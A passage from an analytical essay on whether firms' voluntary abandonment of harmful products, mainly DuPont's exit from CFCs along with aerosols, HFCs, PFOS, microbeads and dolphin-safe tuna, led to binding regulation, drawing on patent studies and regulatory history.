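Falkner argues that DuPont's decision to give up CFCs split the business coalition and made a complete phase-out something that governments could discuss. The Ozone Trends Panel hadn't prescribed any policy, he points out, and producers could have gone on defending the treaty's 50% cut as a reasonable compromise, as most users of CFCs did. The German producer Hoechst followed DuPont in December 1988 and later set a target of 1995, which pulled the German government, and through it the European Community, towards an earlier phase-out.

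The order of events fits his account. In September 1988, EPA head Lee Thomas called for a complete phase-out and said for the first time that countries must go beyond the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). DuPont had taken that position six months earlier. But Thomas had the same scientific findings and cited new studies in September, so some of the change would probably have come anyway.

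DuPont announced its first full-scale replacement plant in the same week as Thomas's statement. The plant would make HFC-134a at Corpus Christi, Texas, starting in 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone*. In March the company had said that replacements for refrigeration were at least five years away, but it now planned to start making one in two years.

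Money explains part of the acceleration. Falkner reports that DuPont committed over $30 million to replacements in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, more than any other company. In late 1987 and early 1988, thirteen CFC producers also pooled their toxicity and environmental testing, which was the slowest step. Car manufacturers jointly announced that they would use HFC-134a as soon as they could get it, and they did so before it had regulatory approval or anybody was making it commercially. Andersen and colleagues say that this gave producers the confidence to invest long before the treaty would have required it.

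In June 1990 governments met in London and revised the treaty to end CFC production by 2000. By the time of that meeting, HFC-134a had moved beyond the laboratory, and a commercial plant for it was due that year. DuPont introduced its first commercial blends, under the name Suva, in 1991, according to the air-conditioning trade paper ACHR News. So a binding deadline for CFCs came shortly before DuPont's main line of replacements was on general sale.

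It took more than DuPont to get the London agreement. Developing countries held out for money and technology, and got a fund to pay for their transition. Producers also benefited, because governments rejected compulsory licensing of the replacement technology. In March 1989, before the revision, President Bush promised that the United States would phase out CFCs by 2000 "provided that safe substitutes are available", which shows how much the replacements mattered to governments.

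DuPont's exit probably made the treaty stricter or brought the phase-out forward. How much difference it made is uncertain, because DuPont, Hoechst, the EPA and the negotiators were all reacting to the same measurements within a couple of years.

### Science or profit?

DuPont has always said that it followed the science. In *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D* (2007), McFarland told a House committee that the company had "voluntarily and unilaterally committed to phase out CFCs" because of the panel's findings, more than two years before governments did the same in London. Another DuPont official testified that nobody discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision.

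Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had commercial reasons to give up CFCs. The new chemicals would be speciality products, made in small volumes by a few companies, and DuPont expected to be strong in that market. They place the real decision in 1986, when DuPont chose to back international limits, and say that the 1988 announcement only sped up a transition that had begun then. If so, the official's testimony could be true, because the company would have settled the question of money two years before March 1988 and had no need to discuss it then. Greenpeace quotes Joseph Glas, who ran the CFC division, as saying that with 70% of a $3 billion market about to disappear through regulation, "there is a tremendous market potential".

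DuPont's CFC patents had expired decades before it acted in 1986, so their expiry can explain why margins were thin but not why DuPont acted when it did. People have nonetheless often suggested that DuPont wanted a ban because the patents had expired, and Mostafa Tolba, who led the United Nations' environment programme, gave this as the industry's reason for supporting the treaty. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that it played no part.

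The two accounts mostly disagree about what DuPont would have done with the same science but no replacement in prospect. The closest thing to a test came in 1980, when the National Academy was forecasting a 16% loss of ozone, far more than the Ozone Trends Panel would later measure, and DuPont's replacements were too toxic or too costly. DuPont organised against regulation. That favours the commercial reading, though DuPont could fairly reply that the 16% was a forecast rather than a measurement, and that it was soon cut by more than three-quarters.

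DuPont's change of mind in March 1988 is the best evidence for its claim that it acted on the science, since only the science had changed in those three weeks. But the science alone doesn't easily explain why DuPont fought limits on some of its replacements two years later, even though those chemicals also put chlorine into the stratosphere.

The 1975 pledge is also open to a moral complaint that doesn't depend on DuPont's motive. For thirteen years it helped DuPont keep legislators' trust while the company went on selling CFCs and decided for itself what counted as reputable evidence. When the evidence arrived, DuPont kept making CFCs for several more years. It argued that customers and governments still needed them, which was largely true, since millions of refrigerators and cars ran on CFC-12. But that defence doesn't answer the complaint about who judged the evidence. A company that wanted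 others to rely on such a pledge could say in advance which measurement would trigger it and let outsiders do the measuring.

Critics also accuse DuPont of changing its account of the replacements to suit itself, since it dismissed them when it opposed regulation and promised them in five years when it wanted a treaty. This accusation is weaker because the five-year estimate, made in 1986, was about right. Suva went on sale five years later.

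### What went wrong for DuPont

DuPont had planned to meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs. The 1987 treaty didn't restrict HCFCs, because they do much less damage to ozone, but by 1988 scientists were warning that HCFC-22 might soon become unacceptable. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, DuPont told Congress that refrigeration couldn't manage the transition without them and that even the threat of regulation would discourage investment. Congress still required HCFC production to end by 2030 in the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, as ACHR News' *Glancing Back CFCs Go to Washington* recounts, and by 1991 DuPont had accepted regulation of the most damaging HCFCs. HFC-134a lasted longer, but it is a strong greenhouse gas and later became subject to a phase-down.

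The company's prospects of profiting from CFCs also worsened. In August 1988 the EPA estimated that producers could make an extra $7.2 billion from price rises caused by the treaty, and might delay the transition to collect it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. The agency proposed to recover the money through fees or by auctioning production rights. Steed replied that DuPont expected no windfall and that such measures would only slow the development of alternatives, but Congress imposed its windfall tax anyway.

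Electronics manufacturers did DuPont the most damage because they switched to something it didn't sell. They had long insisted that CFC-113 was essential, and the American military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, specified it in its contracts. But the solvent only cleaned the circuit boards and wasn't part of the finished product, so manufacturers could clean them another way. In January 1988, two months before DuPont's announcement, AT&T presented a water-based process that it said worked as well. According to Falkner, world consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. The environmental manager of one electronics firm told Maxwell and Briscoe that a ban was bound to come sooner or later and that the company preferred "moving at our own pace".

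DuPont had expected to lose some customers, such as foreign spray-can makers, but demand for its main CFCs fell faster than it had planned. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15% of the uses that once depended on ozone-depleting chemicals had moved to HFCs and similar compounds. Unrelated technologies, better containment and doing without accounted for the other 85%.

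## Did the CFC replacements come before the treaty or because of it?

DuPont backed a limit on CFCs in 1986, governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and DuPont began selling its first commercial blends of replacement refrigerants in 1991. Yet many writers hold that replacements were already available when governments met in Montreal. If they were, CFCs support the claim that a firm needs a replacement product before its restraint can become law, but if the treaty led to the replacements, CFCs are closer to a counterexample.

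### Two readings of one history

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, compares the ozone treaty with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. He argues that governments kept the ozone treaty because it was good value: its estimated benefits to the United States exceeded its costs by so much that the country would have gained even by making the cuts alone. Dugoua quotes him as writing that American manufacturers "had already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives", and cites the economist Geoffrey Heal (2016) for a similar view.

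Economic theory seems to support this reading. In Scott Barrett's 1994 model, each country pays for its own pollution cuts while every country shares the benefit, so each would rather let others do the cutting. No one can force a country to stay in a treaty, so each member must gain from staying. Barrett showed that a treaty can keep many members only when cuts are cheap, and in that case most of them would have cut anyway. By this logic, the ozone treaty's wide membership is evidence that CFCs were cheap to replace.

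But a treaty can be worthwhile for a country even if it is expensive for its chemical firms. Sunstein's argument about costs and benefits relies on the Environmental Protection Agency's 1987 analysis, in which most of the benefits came from Americans avoiding skin cancer. Those benefits were so large that the treaty could have been worthwhile even if the replacements were expensive and unfinished. His argument therefore doesn't depend on his remark about manufacturers.

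Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought the treaty had pushed industry "in directions that two years earlier had been considered impossible". As Dugoua points out, he supports this only with articles from the *New York Times* and a chemical trade magazine. In Benedick's account, replacements played little part in the negotiation, and its outcome was uncertain until the last minute. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancers removed, unexpectedly overruled officials in his own administration, and Britain, the main European opponent, gave up the presidency of the European Community at a convenient moment.

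Both sides cite Edward Parson's history of the ozone treaty (2003). Dugoua relies on it for the manufacturers' abandoned research, and Sunstein for American companies' lead in developing substitutes. The two sides agree that American companies took the lead but disagree about when.

### Counting patents

The economist Eugenie Dugoua tried to settle the question with numbers. In *International Environmental Agreements and Directed Technological Change* (2018), Dugoua acknowledged that negotiations might succeed only once the technology exists, in which case a treaty would spread inventions without causing them. The figures below come from the June 2023 version of Dugoua's article. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* accepted the article three days after the date on that version and published it in 2025, so the two versions are unlikely to differ much.

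She began with 14 molecules, 12 from a December 1988 scientific report on the most promising CFC replacements and two that others had proposed for foams. She then searched the text of 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every English name of each molecule (HCFC-22 has 39 other names). She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one of the 14.

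Counts for the replacements might have risen after 1987 because chemists were patenting more of everything. To account for this, Dugoua compared them with hazardous air pollutants, substances such as benzene and formaldehyde that American law controls because they harm health. These pollutants have industrial uses similar to those of the replacements but no connection with ozone. From a list of 171, she chose the 28 whose counts had most closely tracked those of the replacements before 1987.

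The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group of interest. If patents on a replacement rise from 5 a year to 30, while patents on similar chemicals rise from 5 to 9, the estimated effect of the treaty is 25 minus 4, or 21 extra patents a year.

She estimated about 21 extra patents a year for each molecule between 1988 and 1992, an increase of almost 400% over the pre-treaty average of 5.4. She also found about 13 extra articles a year up to 1995, against an average of 2.2. That is an increase of 576%, although her introduction says 500%. The increase in patents became statistically significant in 1989 and the increase in articles in 1990.

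The weak point of this estimate is that it counts nearly 40% of the patents more than once, because they name more than one of the molecules. She therefore ran a second analysis, a synthetic control, in which she treated the 14 molecules as one and counted each patent once. She compared them with a weighted combination of air pollutants, chosen to match the replacements' record up to 1985. This gave 84 extra patents and 49 extra articles a year, increases of about 135% and 177%.

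The first method implies 294 extra patents a year across the 14 molecules, more than three times as many as the second. Double counting can't explain the whole gap, because the first method counts each patent less than twice on average. The choice of comparison chemicals presumably explains some of the rest. The smaller figure is safer to use, and it still means that patents more than doubled.

An increase of that size is believable. Two economists estimated in 1983 that freezing CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500% to 1,000%. If the treaty raised prices by about that much, each 1% rise in the price of CFCs increased patents on replacements by 0.14% to 0.27%. Studies of energy prices and energy-saving inventions have found responses of about the same size.

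The cause of the increase is harder to establish. Comparing the replacements with air pollutants controls for trends across the chemical industry, but not for other events specific to CFCs. The Ozone Trends Panel's measurements and DuPont's promise to stop producing CFCs both came in March 1988, after the treaty and before patents rose significantly. Dugoua's estimate also includes the effects of the stricter 1990 and 1992 amendments and the national laws that implemented them.

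She tested one rival explanation, that frightened consumers drove the research. Six of the molecules went only into uses that consumers never see, such as industrial chillers, and patents also rose sharply for almost all of them, so consumer pressure is an unlikely cause. But producers could still have read the new science as a sign of stricter rules to come. Falkner reports that DuPont had already revived its research on replacements in 1986, before there was a treaty. Expected regulation, of which the treaty was the strongest sign, explains the increase better than the 1987 text alone.

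### Had the producers hidden a breakthrough?

Some people suspected that the producers had finished their replacements years earlier and kept them secret until a treaty created the market. If so, the flat patent count before 1987 would be misleading.

Dugoua's test relies on what a firm with a secret process would do once governments had signed the treaty. Companies in this industry protect their inventions mainly with patents, because chemists can often work out how a rival's compound was made. Several firms were working on the same molecules, and whichever filed first would keep the others out. If firms had such processes, they would have had every reason to file at once, and the number of patents should have jumped in the months after September 1987.

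The monthly counts rise gradually over the next two years, with no sudden jump. Patents on HFC-134a, one of the replacements, went from an average of one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990. Of the 566 firms that patented on the replacements after 1987, 87% had never done so before, and these newcomers held 43% of the patents.

Dugoua also draws on Parson's history to argue that the main work left was to prove that a compound suited each use, and that a producer couldn't do this secretly because it needed its customers' help. An electronics manufacturer, for example, had to try a new solvent on its own circuit boards.

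The test works well against the idea that companies already had a finished replacement, but less well against the idea that they had a head start, because a few important patents would hardly show in a monthly count of all patents. In the weeks after the treaty, DuPont and its American competitor Allied applied for several patents that later inventors cited heavily, which Dugoua takes as a sign that both had an early advantage in some technologies. Even so, most of the two companies' patents date from after 1989, and a company that already had what it needed would have had little reason to keep filing more every year.

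### How a modest limit led to a ban

Dugoua objects that Barrett's theory treats the cost of cutting pollution as fixed. If a limit makes firms do research, that research lowers the cost of meeting the next limit.

Suppose governments will accept any cut that costs up to $10 per unit of CFCs replaced. The first half of CFC use costs $4 a unit to replace and the second half costs $20, so governments agree to cut only the first half. Companies now know that CFCs will be phased out, so they also work on replacing the difficult uses, and three years later the second half costs only $9 a unit. Governments then agree to cut that too. Insisting on a full ban at the start would have left them with no treaty, and the second half would still cost $20 if they had agreed on nothing.

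The figures are invented, but the pattern of costs comes from Dugoua. She writes that in 1987 a large part of CFC use could be cut cheaply through recycling, more careful use and a few chemicals already in production, such as HCFC-22, which American regulators approved for fast-food packaging in 1988. Beyond that, costs rose steeply, and nobody knew by how much. Negotiators tried and failed to get a full ban in 1987, and got one only through later amendments.

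She doesn't estimate how far costs fell or how much the fall influenced the negotiators. The patents are indirect evidence for the first step, in which a limit leads to research, and the later amendments are consistent with the second. The new measurements of ozone loss also pushed governments towards a ban, and her method can't separate their effect from that of falling costs.

A limit only has this effect if firms believe it will hold, and the treaty's trade restrictions gave them reason to. Members could not trade CFCs, or products containing them such as refrigerators, with countries that stayed outside the treaty. The treaty also threatened to extend the ban to products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113.

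Without the trade restrictions, a country could have refused to sign, gone on making cheap CFCs, and sold them, or refrigerators full of them, to other countries. Producers could have moved their factories there. The firm in the example earns 25 if everyone has to switch and nothing while rivals still sell the original, so its 25 depends on customers being unable to import the original. A treaty without trade restrictions might have left the firm with almost no profit, and so with little reason to pay for research.

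The trade restrictions also gave countries a reason to join. Barrett argued in 1999 that they solved the problem of enforcement, and by 2009 all 196 potential members had ratified the treaty. Andersen and colleagues add that the threat reached countries that hadn't signed, because many factories using these chemicals in the developing world belonged to multinational companies based in member countries or made goods for export to richer countries. Nobody has measured how much of the research was due to the trade restrictions. All the rich countries ratified between April and December 1988, so there are no early and late members to compare.

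### What patent counts leave out

Dugoua uses the number of patents as a stand-in for innovation, as economists commonly do. But a patent doesn't show that an invention works at scale, is safe or has buyers. Her evidence is therefore about research activity, and it can't show when a replacement had been tested and was ready to produce and sell.

Dugoua's search also picks up any patent that mentions one of the molecules. The most cited ones were for medicines, because drug companies had used CFCs as the propellant in asthma inhalers and needed a substitute. That work did help replace CFCs, but it was of little use to refrigerator makers. Other patents may mention a molecule only because it was already on the market and inventors in other fields had begun to use it, in which case the replacement's success would explain the patents. Her results still hold when she gives more weight to patents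 that others cite often, or that name the molecule many times.

DuPont's research in the late 1970s, which it later abandoned, showed which candidates were too toxic or too expensive. Dugoua's patent counts are flat in those years, so patents evidently miss much of the testing that makes a known compound usable. A summary of an earlier version of Dugoua's paper, written for decision-makers, attributes "almost all" of the innovation on replacements to the period after the treaty. That goes too far, because producers already had a list of candidates in 1987 and knew many of their faults.

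The replacement molecules had been known for decades, and Dugoua describes the task as adapting compounds that were new only to the industry. Sunstein's side is therefore right that companies knew of the replacements before the treaty, but most of the work of making them usable came afterward, as Benedick's side argues.

Falkner disputes the idea that the treaty drove the technology, because companies that used CFCs responded very differently to the same treaty. The electronics industry gave up CFCs faster than anyone expected. In refrigeration and air conditioning, the use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. He attributes the difference to the companies' ties to chemical producers. Refrigerator makers worked closely with the producers and waited for them to supply a new refrigerant, while electronics firms had no such ties.

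For spray cans, a replacement clearly came before the treaty, since American companies already used hydrocarbon propellants. After the treaty, European companies at first planned to use HCFC-22. Then a few firms, among them Johnson Wax, began advertising their sprays as "ozone friendly", and the rest of the industry moved to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs once a company had converted its factories. By the end of the 1980s, most European countries were on course to cut CFCs in spray cans by 90%. Falkner thinks this encouraged European governments to consider a stricter treaty in 1990. In this case, the next limit became easier because companies adopted an old technology. That change would not appear in Dugoua's data on 14 molecules, which were chosen for foams, refrigeration and solvents.

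A replacement can also exist without anyone selling it. Hydrocarbons work as refrigerants, but refrigerator makers had rejected them. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten refrigerators that used them. By 1996 hydrocarbon refrigerators had 90% of the German household market, at the expense of the chemical company Hoechst, which had planned to sell HFCs to the same manufacturers. In the United States, safety regulations kept hydrocarbon refrigerators off the market.

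Spray cans and some foams had a replacement before the treaty, but for refrigerators and car air conditioners, the expectation of regulation did much to turn a candidate chemical into a commercial product.

### Is an expected replacement enough?

The CFC case refutes the claim that restraint requires a replacement ready for every important use, because governments passed a binding limit while the main replacement refrigerant was still in safety tests. A weaker claim is that somebody has to expect a replacement, with good reason.

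This version fits the record much better. According to Falkner, producers were confident in 1987 that they could replace CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most important CFCs, and both producers and governments thought a 50% cut over ten years was achievable. Neither producers nor users thought a complete phase-out was feasible, and governments didn't adopt one until three years later, when the industry's view had changed. Dugoua reaches a similar conclusion from the other side of the debate. In her view, countries sign such agreements when they expect the costs to be low, which is different from the costs already being low.

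The fit is less impressive than it looks because the expectation of a replacement depended partly on the rule, as DuPont's five-year estimate did. Governments would hesitate to make a rule unless a replacement was likely, but there would be no replacement without the rule. They could still act because CFCs were cheap to replace in some uses. The treaty limited CFCs as a group, so a country could meet its first targets by cutting their use in spray cans and leave refrigerators for later. Governments therefore needed a ready replacement for only part of the market, as long as one was plausible for the rest.

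The forecast that chemical producers made in 1986 was also more specific than the hope of a new product that almost any company has. It concerned named compounds with known faults, and the producers knew which tests remained and roughly when they would have results. The forecast proved wrong for some compounds, which failed their toxicity tests. Outsiders could also check it. The EPA had its own panel of experts in 1987, and from 1988 the treaty had a permanent technology panel, which recruited engineers from organisations that had already promised to give up the chemicals. Without these checks, governments would have had to take the producers' word, because they never seriously considered paying for the research themselves.

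CFC-113 is a problem even for the weaker claim, because the treaty limited it although producers thought it much harder to replace than the other CFCs. Governments might not have limited it on its own, since it came in a package with chemicals whose replacements looked more promising. But the electronics companies that used it soon managed without it, so an industry's failure to name a replacement is weak evidence that its customers need the product.

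## Did binding rules follow when other firms held back with a replacement in hand?

DuPont's record alone can't show how much a replacement matters, so it helps to ask the same four questions about other firms: what they gave up, what they sold instead and how ready it was, what rule followed, and whether their restraint plausibly influenced it.

### Spray cans, 1975–1978

On 17 June 1975 Johnson Wax, the household-products company now called SC Johnson, announced that it had removed CFCs from its production lines. It was the fifth-largest maker of aerosol sprays in the United States, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. Molina and Rowland's paper was a year old, and nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. Sam Johnson, who ran the company, said only that his scientists thought the paper's hypothesis might be right.

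Johnson Wax gave up almost nothing in its home market. Its chemists found that propane and isobutane, among the cheapest gases, worked as propellants, and the switch saved millions of dollars, according to the company's own account, *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*. Some spray makers had begun moving to such gases before anyone suspected CFCs of harming the ozone layer, so the replacement was already profitable. The main drawback was that these gases burn, so factories in cold climates needed gas detectors and mechanical ventilation. Johnson Wax advertised the change in full-page newspaper notices and printed on its cans that the contents held no gases "claimed to harm the ozone layer". Many buyers cared about this, so giving up CFCs was probably more profitable than continuing to use them, even if competitors did not follow.

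Giving up CFCs cost the company more abroad. It says it left the aerosol business in several countries where it had no replacement, and gave up its British antiperspirants, which led their market, but it doesn't say how much money it lost. The change was also a little less sudden than the announcement implied. The Press' *Aerosol changes* (1975) reported that the New Zealand subsidiary was still reformulating one last product in September 1975.

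Companies that bought CFCs could switch to a replacement, so the first firm to hold back was one of these customers. DuPont, which produced CFCs and had nothing to sell instead, fought the rule and argued for a delay of two or three years.

The rule came three years after Johnson Wax's announcement. In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to ban CFC propellants. The commission denied the petition on 10 July 1975, three weeks after the announcement, as a CPSC notice records. A federal task force had meanwhile decided to wait for a report from the National Academy of Sciences. In September 1976 the academy reported that the ozone hypothesis was sound but advised against regulating yet. A month later the Food and Drug Administration and the EPA proposed a phase-out, and the CPSC eventually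 granted a petition from the NRDC as well. Manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most sprays on 15 October 1978.

The EPA based its part of the ban on the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's Richard Heckert had worked with Congress on drafts of that law because the company's chairman thought cooperation would produce a better statute than resistance.

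These dates fit the academy's report much better than they fit Johnson Wax's announcement. If the restraint mattered, it did so through the market. Gillette and others followed with hydrocarbon sprays, pumps, sticks and roll-ons, and advertised them heavily. Sources disagree about how far the market had moved by 1978. Andersen and colleagues write that almost every American company had stopped using CFCs before the ban, while an article from the reference publisher EBSCO says about 97% of aerosol sprays contained them at the time. Neither claim fits the official statistics well. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978) reports that CFC releases from American aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a drop of about 41% with no federal ban in force. This left regulators with a smaller problem and weaker opposition, but more than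 half of the 1973 emissions remained.

Johnson Wax caused only part of the drop. *Stratospheric Ozone* (Nangle, 1989), a legal history of the rules, gives the main role to consumers, who stopped buying sprays and flooded Congress with letters. Oregon banned CFC sprays the same month that Johnson Wax gave them up. The company was partly responding to the same pressure as the regulators, and a ban would probably have come without its exit, but the exit made the ban easier to impose and may have brought it sooner.

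The replacement seems to have shaped the rule more than the firms' restraint did. The agencies banned only "nonessential" uses, which Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, describes as those with readily available substitutes, so the rule cost businesses and consumers little or nothing. Consistent with this, they exempted products such as asthma inhalers and aircraft-maintenance sprays, where switching was harder. The EPA's next attempt also suggests that substitutes mattered. It never finished its 1980 proposal to limit the other uses of CFCs, where no firm had held back and the substitutes were poor, and in 1983 it told Congress that it had no immediate plans to regulate further. The comparison is imperfect because the forecast of ozone loss and the administration had both changed by then.

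### HFCs and HFOs, 2006–2026

HFCs spare the ozone layer but trap heat. A gas's global warming potential (GWP) is the heat a kilogram of it traps, usually over a century, compared with a kilogram of carbon dioxide. HFC-134a has a GWP of 1,430, and the HFC blend long used in supermarket freezers has a GWP of 3,922. The successors to HFCs, hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), break down in the air within days or weeks. HFO-1234yf, now used in car air conditioners, has a GWP of about 4.

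A European Union rule helped bring HFO-1234yf to market. In 2006 the EU adopted a directive banning refrigerants with a global warming potential above 150 from new types of car. HFC-134a exceeded that limit, and DuPont and Honeywell then developed HFO-1234yf together.

By 2013 DuPont was asking for a worldwide limit on HFCs. *The Montreal Protocol and Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*, a set of company slides by McFarland, endorsed a proposal by the United States, Canada and Mexico to add HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, because the cuts were achievable and industry was "comfortable" with the treaty. DuPont's replacements were further along for some uses than for others. It listed named HFO products for cars, household refrigerators and insulating foam, but only numbered "developmental" refrigerants for home air conditioning and most commercial refrigeration. The ones for home air conditioning would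 cut GWP by between half and three-quarters. A second list, of other companies' options, included carbon dioxide and hydrocarbons, which no chemical company could patent as refrigerants.

DuPont kept selling HFCs while it lobbied for a limit on them. So did Honeywell, and so did Chemours, which took over DuPont's refrigerant business in 2015. The firm in the earlier invented example would have done the same. The HFC case is therefore evidence about whether a replacement turns producers into allies of regulation, but not about self-restraint, because none of these firms held back.

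Their support didn't save the first American rule. In 2015 the EPA moved some HFCs from its list of safe substitutes to its prohibited list, using a section of the Clean Air Act that requires manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting substances with safe alternatives. Mexichem Fluor, which made one of the newly prohibited HFCs, sued. The EPA argued that a manufacturer "replaces" a CFC every time it uses the substitute. In August 2017 a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer has finished replacing a CFC once it switches to the substitute, so the agency could not order companies that had already moved to HFCs to move again. Chemours and Honeywell sided with the EPA and asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the Court declined in 2018. The agency wanted the rule and the leading producers had a product to sell under it, but the statute was about ozone, which HFCs don't harm.

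The producers then lobbied the government. Chemours had told the EPA in May 2017 that it had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in HFOs, and asked for help protecting that investment, according to The Intercept's *How a DuPont Spinoff Lobbied the EPA* (2018). In June 2018 an industry coalition that included Chemours, Honeywell and Daikin urged President Trump to send the Senate the Kigali Amendment, the 2016 agreement that added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. In their letter, they wrote of a head start for American industry. DuPont had helped set up the coalition, now called the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, in 1980 to resist limits on CFCs.

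Trump didn't send the Kigali Amendment to the Senate, but in December 2020 he signed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act (AIM Act), which Congress had attached to a large spending bill. The act gives the EPA three powers, listed in the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Extends Compliance Deadlines and Weakens Coverage for HFC Regulations*: to cut the production and consumption of HFCs by 85% by 2036, to manage HFCs already in use, and to restrict HFCs sector by sector. The Senate approved the amendment in 2022.

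Congress probably would not have limited HFCs in 2020 without the producers' support. The same Congress passed no general limit on greenhouse gases, and few other climate measures had both manufacturers and environmental groups lobbying for them. State law also helped, because California and several other states adopted HFC limits after the court's ruling, and manufacturers preferred one federal schedule to differing state rules.

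The supply cuts are still in force, but the EPA has loosened its limits on particular kinds of equipment. A 2023 rule had capped the global warming potential of refrigerants in new supermarket systems at 150 or 300, depending on the equipment. In May 2026 the agency postponed those caps until January 2032 and set an interim limit of 1,400 from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026). It also extended the deadline for some cooling equipment in chip factories to 2030. In *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), the agency called the old deadlines "burdensome and unrealistic". Food retailers had complained that substitutes were scarce and expensive. The EPA expects the changes to save $976 million in engineering costs, mostly for supermarkets, the legal publisher Mondaq reports.

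Part of the industry is suing to keep the stricter HFC rule. HARDI (2026), an association of heating and refrigeration distributors, and two groups of contractors argue that letting supermarkets install HFC systems for longer raises demand while the law cuts supply. They cite the EPA's own projection that refrigerant prices will rise by 12% to 24% by 2029. HARDI also says that industry proposed the original timetable in 2021. Several state attorneys general and the NRDC have sued as well (Gray, 2026, *EPA Faces New Lawsuits Over HFC Refrigerant Rule Rollback*); the NRDC's *Petition for Review* (2026) is dated 20 July. A separate attempt to curb the EPA's powers under the law failed in June, when the Supreme Court let a ruling in the agency's favour stand (Kurt, 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

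The dispute fits the earlier argument about customers. A supermarket has to buy a new system to use the new refrigerants, so a replacement that suits the producer does little for the supermarket. Distributors and contractors who have stocked and trained for the change would now lose out if it were reversed. No agency can repeal the supply cuts, because Congress wrote them into the statute.

HFOs may turn out to be the next mistake. HFO-1234yf breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water, can poison aquatic plants and is very hard to remove from drinking water. Its manufacture uses carbon tetrachloride, a probable carcinogen that also destroys ozone. Many products sold as HFOs are blends with HFCs, and one that Chemours advertised for ice rinks has a GWP of 1,282. Carbon dioxide, propane and ammonia avoid most of these problems, though some of them are flammable or toxic.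 Their profit margins are low, and few companies lobby for them. Chemours asked the EPA for a "level playing field" against them. A producer with a patented replacement wants a rule that restricts the old product but allows its new one, and may resist a rule that favours something better.

### Flame retardants, microbeads, Scotchgard and tuna

PentaBDE was a flame retardant used in the foam of American sofas. Great Lakes Chemical, its only American producer, agreed in November 2003 to stop making it by the end of 2004, and already sold a replacement, Firemaster 550. California and the European Union had both adopted bans earlier that year, so the market was already closing. The company's exit still made a federal rule easier. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA can label a use of a chemical "new", and anyone who wants to begin that use must then notify the agency, which can forbid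 it. An ongoing use doesn't count as new, so the EPA could issue its 2006 rule for pentaBDE only because production had ended. The rule is weaker than a ban, but it binds every competitor, and the EPA didn't have to prove first that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk. Firemaster 550 has since turned up in household dust, and a small rat study linked it to weight gain and early puberty.

Plastic microbeads, the scrubbing grains in face washes and some toothpastes, passed through sewage works into lakes and the sea. Unilever said in December 2012 that it would stop using them by 2015, and Johnson & Johnson and Procter & Gamble later committed to doing so by 2017. Ground nut shells, salt and silica could replace them and were already on the market. Illinois passed the first state ban in June 2014. President Obama signed the federal Microbead-Free Waters Act on 28 December 2015, and its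 ban on manufacture took effect in July 2017. The companies' promises probably helped, since legislators could see that a ban was feasible and the companies had little left to defend. The companies also had a reason to want the federal law, because it overrode differing state laws, including a strict one that California had passed that October. The act covers only rinse-off products, and so leaves out make-up and lotions, where manufacturers had made no comparable promises.

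3M's case is less clear-cut because its replacement wasn't finished. PFOS, the basis of the company's Scotchgard stain repellent, had turned up in blood samples across the country. In May 2000, after talks with the EPA about the chemical, 3M said it would stop making PFOS and related compounds. The affected products brought in about 2% of its sales. By 2003, 3M had introduced a new Scotchgard made with a shorter molecule called PFBS. The EPA proposed a rule against new uses of PFOS in October 2000 and completed it in two stages in 2002, through the same process it later used for pentaBDE. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants, restricted PFOS worldwide in 2009. 3M's withdrawal clearly mattered for the American rule, which required that no producer remain. PFBS leaves the body much faster than PFOS, but a 2021 EPA assessment linked it to thyroid and kidney effects.

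StarKist had the easiest replacement because it could buy tuna caught another way. In the eastern Pacific, fishing crews set their nets around dolphins because large tuna swim beneath them, and many dolphins drowned. After a two-year boycott, StarKist's owner Heinz announced on 12 April 1990 that it would buy only tuna caught without harming dolphins, and its two main competitors made the same promise within hours. Congress set a legal standard for "dolphin-safe" labels that November, and in 1992 it passed a ban on selling any other tuna, starting in June 1994. A labelling bill had been before Congress since 1989, so StarKist didn't start the process. But once all three big canners had switched, hardly any American company had a reason to oppose a ban on sales, and canners that kept their promise gained from a rule against false labels. The fleets that stopped following dolphins often set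 their nets around floating objects instead, which catches more sharks, turtles and young tuna.

### Where a replacement existed and the rule stalled

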